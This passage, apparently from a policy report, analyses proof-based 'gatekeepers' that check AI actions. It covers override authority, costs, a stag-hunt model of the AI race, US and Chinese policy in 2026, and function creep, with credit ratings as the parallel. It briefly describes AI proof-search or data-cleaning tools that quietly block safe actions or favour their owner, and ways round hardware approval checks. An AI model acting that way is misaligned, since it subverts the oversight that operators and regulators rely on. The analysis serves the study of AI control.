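All these arrangements need somebody with time to use them, and some decisions come too fast for anyone to review one at a time. The gate for the seven simulated robots took about two milliseconds to check where they might go. In the Iberian blackout, two large groups of generators disconnected a second apart. At Knight Capital, the faulty router made an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes.

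Writing as davidad, Dalrymple accepted this in 2022 and kept people out of "the innermost loops of real-time action". People can still usefully intervene at two points. They can stop the whole system once they notice a problem, as Knight's staff needed to do, or decide beforehand what the gate should allow in an emergency. A grid operator might approve a rule that lets lines carry 10 per cent more power than usual for five minutes if a power station fails. Such rules help only in emergencies that somebody has foreseen, but engineers can include them in the proof, so using them doesn't give up the guarantee.

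If one gate served a whole industry, there might be enough time to decide whether to overrule it, but it might not be obvious who should decide. Suppose 50 waterworks use the same gate and every local manager can force any action through. If each manager has a 1 per cent chance per year of making a serious mistake with that power, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 40 per cent. An attacker would also need to deceive only one of the 50 managers.

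If only a regulator can approve overrides, an error in the shared model could make all 50 plants request them at once. At ten minutes per request, a single duty officer would need more than eight hours to answer them all, and would know less about each plant than its own staff. The officer would also have to decide which requests to handle first. Meanwhile, 50 backup controllers would be running at once, a situation that may never have been tested.

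The waterworks could divide the authority to overrule the gatekeeper according to who bears the risk. Any plant could stop its own AI, and two people on site could force through an action that affects only that plant. An action that affects others would need their agreement or the regulator's. For example, a manager could fill the tank above its normal limit to help fight a fire if any overflow would stay on the site, but would need agreement before draining a reservoir that three towns share.

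## Can gated AI compete, or would gating have to be compulsory?

A company that puts its AI behind a gate has to pay for the model and proofs used to check actions, and for staff who can overrule a refusal. A competitor without a gate pays for none of these, and its AI can act immediately. Companies will adopt gated AI by choice if it is profitable anyway. Otherwise, gates will probably spread only where someone requires them.

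### What a gate costs

Most of the modelling cost comes before the gate approves anything, and it is largely fixed, so each operator pays less when more of them share it. If a model of a pumping station costs £10 million, one waterworks may find it too expensive, but 50 with similar equipment could split the cost and pay £200,000 each. Proofs have been expensive too, though AI is making them cheaper.

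Refused actions cost money for as long as the gate runs. On a dry day, an ungated AI could add 10 units to the slow-draining tank without an overflow, but the gate allows only 4.

Delay matters most when AI is improving quickly. If a supplier releases a better AI every two months and a deployment gate takes six months to certify each version, a company using that gate will always be about three versions behind its ungated competitors. An action gate avoids this delay because it checks each action regardless of which AI proposed it, so the company can install a new version the day it comes out.

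A deployment gate may also require a less capable AI. Dalrymple expected developers to adapt a powerful model until the verifier could check it, for instance by pruning its network or training a smaller one to imitate it. Either method could remove some of the ability the customer was paying for.

The best evidence on these drawbacks would come from giving a certified controller and an uncertified one the same job. ARIA planned such a comparison in simulation but cancelled that part of the programme before it produced a result.

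Existing experiments do not show whether a certified controller can beat an uncertified one on a real grid. In the test with four simulated F-16s, Mehmood and colleagues compared the gate with the backup controller flying alone, not with an ungated AI. Žikelić and colleagues got a low guarantee for an agent that seemed to perform well. This suggests a commercial problem, because customers who judge a controller by its guarantee will undervalue such an agent.

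### Where a gate could pay for itself

Gates make most commercial sense where buyers already reject AI because they can't rely on it. In these fields, gated AI has to beat only the controller already in use. Dalrymple wanted early applications to come from such fields and to have an existing controller for comparison. Ammann makes a related point, that poor verification keeps society from adopting useful AI as well as from preventing accidents.

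Suppose an AI could save a grid operator £100 million a year without a gate. With a gate, refusals and delays cut the saving to £60 million, and the gate costs £10 million a year to maintain, which leaves £50 million. If the operator's own rules or its regulator would never allow the AI without a gate, the operator gains £50 million a year by installing the AI with one.

If the operator is free to use the AI without a gate, the gate costs it £50 million a year. Suppose a major blackout does £5 billion of damage and the gate cuts the yearly chance of one from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The gate then prevents £100 million of expected damage a year, twice what it costs. But if the operator pays for only a tenth of the damage, the gate saves it £10 million a year, so it would make more money without the gate.

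Making the operator liable for all the damage could fix this without requiring anyone to install a gate. But a £5 billion bill might bankrupt the operator, so the law would probably have to require insurance too. An advertising agency whose worst mistake costs £1 million to put right would have little reason to buy a gate under either rule.

### Two players in a race

Competition between developers of very powerful AI is harder to deal with, because the winner might take most of the benefits. In an appendix to his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple models it as a two-player game in which each player chooses a safe design or a mainstream one. The safe design keeps superhuman AI behind gates until the acute risk period is over.

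Winning the race with mainstream AI and avoiding an accident is worth 1. An accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever causes it. The main assumptions are:

- Mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident, and a safe design has a 0.6 per cent chance.
- A player with a safe design has only a 5 per cent chance of beating a mainstream rival. Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win.
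- If mainstream AI wins without an accident, the loser gets 0.1. If a safe design wins, the loser gets 99 per cent as much as the winner, because the winner is supposed to share.
- The restriction lasts ten years, during which gated AI yields 16.9 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.
- Players discount the future by 5.33 per cent a year, an American interest rate at the time.

At that discount rate, the first ten years contain about 40.5 per cent of the future's total value. Winning with a safe design is therefore worth (0.169 × 0.405) + 0.595 = 0.66.

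A mainstream player facing a safe one wins 95 per cent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The cases where it loses add about 0.03, for a total of 0.51. If both players choose mainstream, each can expect half of the average of 1 and 0.1, or 0.28. The payoffs to a player are:

| Player's choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
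|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by matching the other's choice, whether safe or mainstream. Both matching outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning neither player can gain by switching alone.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives nuclear deterrence as an example. If two countries could each still retaliate after an attack, each would rather not attack, provided it is sure the other won't either.

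### How sure a player has to be

The calculations from here on are ours, based on Dalrymple's assumptions. Let *q* be the probability that the other player will choose safe. Choosing safe is better when

0.66*q* + 0.08(1 − *q*) > 0.51*q* + 0.28(1 − *q*)

This simplifies to 0.15*q* > 0.20(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above about 57 per cent. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either design should choose mainstream, even though both would be better off if both chose safe designs.

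The result also depends heavily on *p*, the accident risk of mainstream AI. Against a safe player, mainstream yields about 0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.03, which is more than the 0.66 from playing safe when *p* is below about 34 per cent. Against a mainstream player, mainstream is better unless *p* is above about 93 per cent. So if *p* is below about 34 per cent, mainstream is the better choice whatever the other player does.

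Dalrymple calls his 50 per cent "minimally confident" because it lies midway between being certain of an accident and being certain of none. He didn't estimate it from evidence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a lower figure for a related risk. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he said last year that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That risk isn't quite the same as the accident risk in the game, but a player who used his figure for *p* would choose mainstream.

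The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same:

| Changed assumption | Confidence needed that the other will choose safe |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Mainstream AI has a 40% accident risk | 82% |
| The loser to a safe design gets half as much as the winner | 98% |
| Players discount the future by 1% a year | 32% |
| Players discount the future by 15% a year | No level is enough |
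| Safe designs have an accident risk above 24% | No level is enough |

The discount rate alone can reverse the decision. A government that cares about the distant future might accept the restriction with fairly weak assurances that its rival would comply, while a start-up whose investors want 15 per cent a year would refuse it even if it were certain of this. Dalrymple used the 1 per cent rate in a separate chart.

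Sharing the benefits matters almost as much. The safe design is attractive largely because the loser gets nearly everything the winner does, and a proof about accidents can't guarantee that. Both players would need to trust an institution to divide the benefits, which is the problem Dalrymple's open agency was meant to solve.

The game is less sensitive to the 0.6 per cent accident risk for safe designs. That figure looks optimistic, given how many errors researchers have found in verified systems. The safe equilibrium holds until the risk reaches about 24 per cent, though, so imperfect proofs could still support an agreement. But both players would have to believe the lower figure, and neither could test it by experiencing catastrophes.

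Agreement is harder with more than two players. Suppose there are ten, and a single mainstream player is enough to leave the rest with the payoff of 0.08. If each of the other nine has an independent 90 per cent chance of choosing safe, the chance that they all do is only 39 per cent. For that chance to reach 57 per cent, each would have to be about 94 per cent likely to choose safe.

### A 95 per cent safety tax

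Dalrymple requires gated AI to yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. That condition would allow a safety tax of up to 95 per cent, which few companies would accept willingly.

In the game, this tax applies only while the restriction lasts, and most of the payoff comes after that. With a ten-year restriction and a 5 per cent yield, two safe players would still get 0.61 each, and a player who switched to mainstream would get 0.51. Even if gated AI yielded nothing for ten years, two safe players would get 0.59 each, and a player who switched would get 0.50.

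But a company has to survive until then. If it earns £5 million while its competitor earns £100 million, it can't afford to train the next model, and a bank is unlikely to lend it money on the expectation that the acute risk period will end. The objection is therefore strong for companies that compete in a market, but weaker for governments, which can pay for gated AI out of taxes.

The length of the restriction matters more than the yield. At a yield of 5 per cent, the safe equilibrium disappears if the restriction lasts longer than about 14 years, slightly less than the 15 years Dalrymple gave as his upper limit.

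He also marked on a chart what he thought people expected in 2024, which was that the restriction would last 30 years and gated AI would yield 3 per cent. On those figures, two safe players get 0.23 each, less than the 0.28 they would get if both chose mainstream, so neither would want an agreement. Dalrymple describes the chart in words in a revised edition of the thesis.

A successful programme was supposed to change these beliefs to 13 years and 6 per cent. That would make it an equilibrium again for both players to choose the safe option, but each would need to be about 87 per cent confident that the other would choose it too. Even if ARIA had changed these beliefs as planned, the players might still have trusted each other too little to cooperate.

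### When players disagree about the danger

The game assumes that both players hold the same beliefs. Suppose player A thinks mainstream AI has a 50 per cent accident risk, while player B thinks the risk is 25 per cent. If A chooses safe AI, B expects a payoff of 0.75 from mainstream AI and 0.66 from safe AI. B will therefore choose mainstream AI even if A has publicly promised to use only gated AI.

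A can predict that B will choose mainstream. A safe player facing a mainstream one gets only 0.08, so A chooses mainstream too. A then expects 0.28 and B expects 0.41, but each believes it would get 0.66 if both chose safe. Both would therefore gain from a binding agreement to choose safe, even though they disagree about the danger.

The model therefore supports a binding rule when beliefs differ. To keep B from defecting, the rule would have to impose an expected penalty of at least 0.09, or 9 per cent of the value of winning with mainstream AI. If inspectors caught B only half the time, the penalty when caught would have to be at least twice that. Few courts could collect a fine that large from a company or country that had just won the race, so the rule would have to stop the AI before it won.

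Real developers make decisions repeatedly, so there may be an alternative to a central authority. If A could quickly see that B had abandoned its gate, A could threaten to abandon its own, and B would then expect 0.41 instead of 0.66. This threat might deter B, but only if A noticed before B had a decisive lead.

A binding rule would also affect players differently depending on whether they want an agreement. B would like both sides to be restricted but can't be trusted to comply. A player who expects the restriction to last 30 years would prefer no restriction on anyone, so a universal rule would force that player to accept what it considers a worse outcome.

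### What a universal rule would need

A universal rule would first have to define which AI it covers. If it covered every system, small companies would suffer most. A certificate costing £20 million, for example, would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns £10 billion, but two-thirds of the revenue of one that earns £30 million, so large developers might welcome such a rule. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the American Federal Trade Commission, warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". Exempting small companies would avoid this problem but leave some AI ungated.

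Countries would also have to check one another's certificates. The zero-knowledge proofs that Dalrymple suggested for this need a lot of computing power, though the amount is falling. Detecting AI that has no certificate would be harder, because a country could show its rivals a valid certificate for one system while running an uncertified one in a different building.

One way to deal with this is to put the check in the hardware. A chip could block a large model from running unless the model's digital fingerprint was on a list of approved systems and the approval hadn't expired. Someone who wanted to run an uncertified model would have to tamper with thousands of chips or obtain chips without the check, such as those sold before the rule took effect.

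This would work as a deployment gate but not as an action gate. The chip can identify a model, but the arithmetic it performs doesn't show whether the result will open a valve or answer a homework question. To check each action, an operator would still need a gate at the valve.

Controls on who has chips already face difficulties, and a gating rule would have the harder task of also controlling what people run on them. The United States restricts which chips China can buy, and in November 2026 it took further steps to restrict access through data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026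 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Hardware enforcement would give enormous power to whoever maintains the list of approved systems. They could shut down a rival's AI by letting its approval expire, and anyone who stole the digital key that signs approvals could approve any system. Countries could divide the key so that, for example, any three of five countries had to sign each approval. No country could then approve or block a system alone, but three could stop the other two from using advanced AI at all.

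### What governments and laboratories did in 2026

Most of the main American proposals of 2026 would have made developers test, report or submit to audits, and a few would have let officials stop a model. None would have required an AI's actions to be proven safe before it carried them out, as a gatekeeper mandate would. The talks between the United States and China did not amount to such a mandate either.

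On 29 September, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and outsiders check the controls. A committee of each company's board would review the results.

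The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts says it has no formal enforcement mechanism. In December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under the accord, the auditors assess whether a company's controls work, but the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any faults.

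Audits could still help in a stag hunt by giving each company good reason to believe that the others were being careful, which might make it confident enough to do the same. They would do much less to sway a company that would choose mainstream AI whatever its rivals did. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. The institute wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers.

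*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). "Proof" here seems to mean ordinary evidence of care, not a mathematical proof about what an AI will do.

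Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic drafted. It would apply only to developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion. Registered outsiders would regularly evaluate these developers and their models.

To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model might foreseeably, and soon, cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. This reverses default refusal, because a model could go ahead unless the government showed it was dangerous.

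The closest proposal to a compulsory gate came from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House. Under her National AI Charter Act, AI companies would need a public charter, and high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Officials would run this deployment gate using tests instead of a proof. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) calls the proposal a framework, not an introduced bill, and notes that it doesn't define "AI company".

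The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so some of these ideas may advance in 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts bills on the safety of frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain because Trump remains president. Some members of both parties support mandatory kill switches. A kill switch would let people stop an AI that was already causing trouble, whereas a gatekeeper has to block an unsafe action before it happens.

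The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That is a limit on what AI may do alone, but AsiaOne's account of his remarks mentions no way for either country to check that the other is complying.

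Neither Trump nor Xi seems close to accepting a universal gate, which fits Ammann's judgement that agreement on one has become less likely. Trump told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation but also promotes open-source AI, which people can copy and run on their own computers without a gate. The new warning channel might help the two governments respond to an accident, but a country that had secretly stopped gating its AI would have no reason to use it.

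## What makes a gatekeeper's authority grow?

A gatekeeper's authority could spread much further than its builders planned, even if no government makes gates compulsory. This might happen because of its design, for instance if its specification starts to cover more actions, or because of the companies, insurers, courts and regulators that decide who must use the gate and what effect its verdicts have.

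To separate these causes, hold one fixed and ask whether the remit would still expand. Here is the test applied to three changes at the waterworks:

| Change | Would the remit grow if the design stayed fixed? | Would it grow if the institutions stayed fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator makes 50 other waterworks install the same gate | Yes | No |
| An AI adds water pressure to the specification of a gate that may refuse "any unsafe order" | No | Yes |
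| The company buys a general risk predictor, and managers start sending it purchases and job offers | No | No |

In the second case, the design can widen the gatekeeper's remit only because people described that remit loosely. The third case requires both a flexible design and willing managers, so the company could prevent it by changing either one.

### What the software could do by itself

A proof checker has no goals and seeks nothing. If the institutions never changed, it could do the same job for a century.

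The AI systems that write the models and search for proofs are harder to rule out as a cause of a gatekeeper's growing authority. Ammann assumes that they can help without anyone trusting them blindly, but accepts that how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

Dalrymple also planned for them to clean data by proposing corrections that make measurements consistent and plausible. Suppose the records for the tank with the slow drain show that rain and leaks once added 4 units in a single step. If the AI wrongly dismisses this as a sensor fault, the model keeps its limit of 3 units and the gate approves orders it should refuse. If the AI instead accepts a faulty reading of 5 units as real, the gate must refuse any order to add water to a tank that holds 80. In both cases, reviewers might see only tidy data.

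An AI that searches for proofs can't make a sound checker accept a false one, but if the gatekeeper refuses unproven actions by default, the AI can block a safe action by failing to find a proof. An AI that searched harder for proofs for its owner's plans than for a competitor's would give the owner a hidden veto over the competitor. Applicants could protect themselves by supplying their own proofs. Engineers could also test the search with plans they already know to be provable.

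These distortions change who benefits from a gate's authority and may not widen it, but a broader specification can. Dalrymple wanted the programme's specifications to focus on harm that might come from within the system itself. At the waterworks, that would mean floods caused by the AI's own pumps. If the specification instead required that the town never run short of water, whatever the cause, the gate's owner would have a reason to seek control over farmers who draw from the same river.

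### Ten thousand small risks

Every gate can meet its own limit while the total risk is still unacceptable. Suppose 10,000 independent deployments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one harm. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the average deployment could have a risk of only about one in a million.

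A limit of one in a million per deployment works even if the deployments aren't independent, because the chance of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If all 10,000 gates share a model, and one rare situation missing from that model causes all the harm, the chance of any harm could be as low as 1 in 10,000. But if that situation arose, it would cause 10,000 accidents at once. Somebody therefore has to keep a joint record of how many deployments there are, what risk each carries and which models they share, since no single operator has that information.

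A body can keep track of total risk without having the power to refuse actions. A national registry could divide a total risk of 1 per cent into 10,000 allowances of one in a million and leave each local gate to enforce its own. The registry would never see individual actions, such as an order to a pump. A hospital that needed more than one allowance could take over those of operators that had shut down.

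The registry would still gain some power when the 10,001st operator applied, because it could turn the newcomer away or cut everyone's allowance. With 20,000 deployments, each allowance would be one in two million, and some gates would have to refuse actions they used to approve. A published formula would give the registry less discretion over who loses out, but cuts would still be needed. Central refusal is easier to justify when separate actions combine within seconds, as when many brokers sell at once, because the account would reveal the problem too late.

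Participants at the ARIA programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked whether researchers could build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts. Such a proof could cover interactions that a sum of risks leaves out. But researchers would still need the registry's records to know which parts existed.

### How small changes add up

Adding one use to an existing gate is usually easier than deciding from scratch whether it should have that use. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines **function creep** as a change in a data-processing system's proper purpose that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". A system can come to do something different in kind through changes that people hardly notice. The paper relates this to ratchet effects, where a change is easy to make but hard to reverse, and to policy spillovers, where a policy in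 one field affects another.

The gate at the waterworks might keep a log of the orders it refuses. After a year, managers might use the log to decide which engineers to promote. The insurer might then ask for a copy, and the council might start giving contracts only to companies with few refusals. The gate would still block only orders to pumps, but its decisions would also affect people's careers and a company's income.

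An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, criticises most definitions of function creep, including Koops's, for attributing it to a system's technical properties alone. It argues that creep is normal for algorithmic systems because they are easy to change and closely tied to politics. This applies well to the general risk predictor, but less to an interlock with one level sensor.

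Liability could lead operators to install gates even where the law doesn't require them. After an accident, a manager who used an approved gate can point to accepted practice, while one who didn't has to explain why. Insurers could add to this incentive by charging less to operators with gates. Suppose an insurer charges a waterworks £1 million a year without a gate and £600,000 with one, and the gate costs £300,000 a year. The waterworks saves £100,000 a year by installing it, even if its managers think it will never prevent an accident. If the law also requires insurance and every insurer insists on a gate, the gate is compulsory in practice. These incentives could outweigh the competitive pressure to do without a gate.

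Reusing an approved gate also takes less work than building and defending a new one. Ammann wants organisations to be able to use each other's proofs, for instance so that one team can build on another's verified component. This would make verification much more useful, but it would also give a busy official a reason to choose an already approved gate over one that fits the job better. The official would find that choice even easier if they trusted the words "proved safe" too much.

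### Credit ratings become law

Nobody has used a gatekeeper long enough to show how these incentives work, but American credit rating agencies have a longer record. They grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and investors originally paid for the grades as advice.

*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history that draws on SEC archives, explains how bond ratings gained legal force. In the early twentieth century, American court cases encouraged the idea that using ratings showed good business judgement. Liability might help a gatekeeper spread in the same way. Then, in 1936, regulators restricted banks to bonds that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade, or fairly safe.

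In the early 1970s, after many stockbrokers failed, the SEC decided to extend its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. When a broker calculates its capital, it has to deduct part of the value of its securities, in case their price falls. With a deduction of 15 per cent, $100 million of bonds counts as $85 million.

The SEC's 1972 draft rule didn't mention credit ratings. The SEC received 151 letters in response, and nine, including one from the brokers' own association, recommended adding ratings to the rule. Some SEC staff preferred market prices. They knew that one agency had rated the railway company Penn Central a prime borrower until three weeks before it went bankrupt in 1970.

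The SEC adopted ratings anyway in June 1975. It allowed smaller deductions for bonds that "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" considered investment grade, but didn't define the term. The following March, it confirmed in a letter that the term meant Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Congress and the leading newspapers paid no attention to this part of the rule.

The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) says the term was adopted "solely" for calculating these deductions. By 2005, other people had found many more uses for it:

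- The SEC used ratings to limit what money market funds could buy.
- Congress used them to define which securities counted as mortgage-related.
- The Department of Education used them to judge whether colleges were financially sound enough to take part in student aid.
- California used them to regulate insurers' investments.
- Foreign regulators and private contracts relied on them too.

The agencies' authority would have grown even if they had issued exactly the same grades throughout, so by the test, this growth was institutional. It happened even though the SEC's staff had doubts from the start.

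The agencies later gave investment-grade ratings to mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*, critics argue that the ratings were too favourable because the issuers paid for them. An official inquiry in 2011 called the 1975 rule a "watershed event". The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that the rule protected the agencies from competition, so they could keep their business even if their ratings became less informative. The historian Richard Sylla treated the rule as a minor detail in 2002, before the crisis.

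The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave federal agencies a year to review their rules for references to credit ratings, and ordered them to replace those references with their own standards of creditworthiness, according to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 2B*. Most of the Act added to existing rules, but this section removed text from them, as Mollengarden points out in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*. The SEC replaced ratings in its rules for companies that sell securities (SEC, 2011). Their removal from its rules on brokers' finances, where it had first used them, did not take effect until July 2014 (SEC, 2014).

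The same three agencies still earned 91 per cent of the industry's revenue in March 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Investors may value the agencies' ratings, so this doesn't prove that the reform failed. But the order applied only to federal regulations and left ratings in place in state insurance codes and private contracts.

A gatekeeper could gain authority in much the same way. Its yes-or-no verdict would be as easy to write into a rule as a rating is, and only a few suppliers might be approved to provide gatekeepers. If the company that wants its AI approved also pays the gatekeeper's supplier, the supplier will have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies.

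A gatekeeper differs from a rating agency in two important ways. First, other people can check a proof certificate, whereas a rating is an opinion about the future. This makes a proof-based gate harder to corrupt, though its model still contains judgements. A gate that estimates risk is much closer to a rating agency. Second, a gatekeeper is more powerful, because it can itself keep the pump switched off, while a poor rating stops nobody until a rule or an investor acts on it.

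### Ways to limit growth

Six limits could help keep a gatekeeper's authority narrow. Each works against a particular cause and has its own weakness:

| Limit | Cause it addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A written remit | Loose wording that lets a new specification bring in new actions | Officials add a little to it after every accident |
| Expiry dates | Rules that stay in force because nobody has to reconsider them | Renewal becomes automatic |
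| Separate gates with separate owners | One owner gaining control as others reuse its gate | The owners all buy the same model |
| Narrow physical powers | A new model or specification that could block other kinds of action | A law or contract gives the verdict force elsewhere |
| Appeal | An AI or a supplier that unfairly shapes what passes | Nobody with enough knowledge or time hears the case |
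| A ban on using a verdict outside its model | Insurers, courts and regulators borrowing the verdict | People rely on it informally |

ARIA described guardrails "for a given application", and that phrase is a reasonable start for a written remit. A stronger remit would list the pumps and valves whose commands the gate may block, and require someone other than the gate's owner to approve any addition to the list.

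Expiry dates need to cover both the gate's certificates and the rule that makes people use the gate. The SEC's 1975 rule shows why. In 1977, SEC officials reported that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had failed to examine New York City's finances properly before its fiscal crisis, but they didn't propose reviewing the agencies' status or the rule. If the rule had been due to expire that year, the SEC would have had to decide whether to keep it. Too many renewals would weaken this protection, since an office renewing 10,000 certificates a year would have to handle about 40 every working day.

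Separate ownership did not stop ratings from spreading either, because the rules gave authority to all three agencies as a group. Dividing gates among many owners would limit each owner's power, but a regulator could still require everyone to use one of the gates.

Limiting what a gatekeeper can physically control is the best protection against its authority growing through design changes. If the gate is connected only to the pump switch, a new specification can't make it block a payment. But this does little to stop institutions from giving it more authority, since the rating agencies gained theirs without any physical powers.

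Appeals are hard to organise because whoever hears them must understand the gate's model. In 1976, members of Congress wanted to let cities appeal to the SEC against a lower credit rating. An SEC commissioner objected that this would draw the agency into judging which cities might default, and Congress dropped the idea. Ammann wants such decisions to be contestable but doesn't propose a procedure. An appeal body for gatekeepers could employ its own modellers and order a supplier to correct a model, without having to approve the disputed action.

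A ban on using a gatekeeper's verdicts outside their model most directly addresses what happened to credit ratings, and is easiest to introduce early. The SEC could have said in its 1975 rule that ratings counted only for brokers' capital. That wouldn't have bound Congress or the states, but it might have made others think before copying the term. By 2010, every federal agency had to search its own regulations for references to ratings. A ban for gatekeepers would also have to cover private contracts. Otherwise, an insurer could still refuse to cover a hospital because a gatekeeper designed for water pumps had never approved the hospital's AI.
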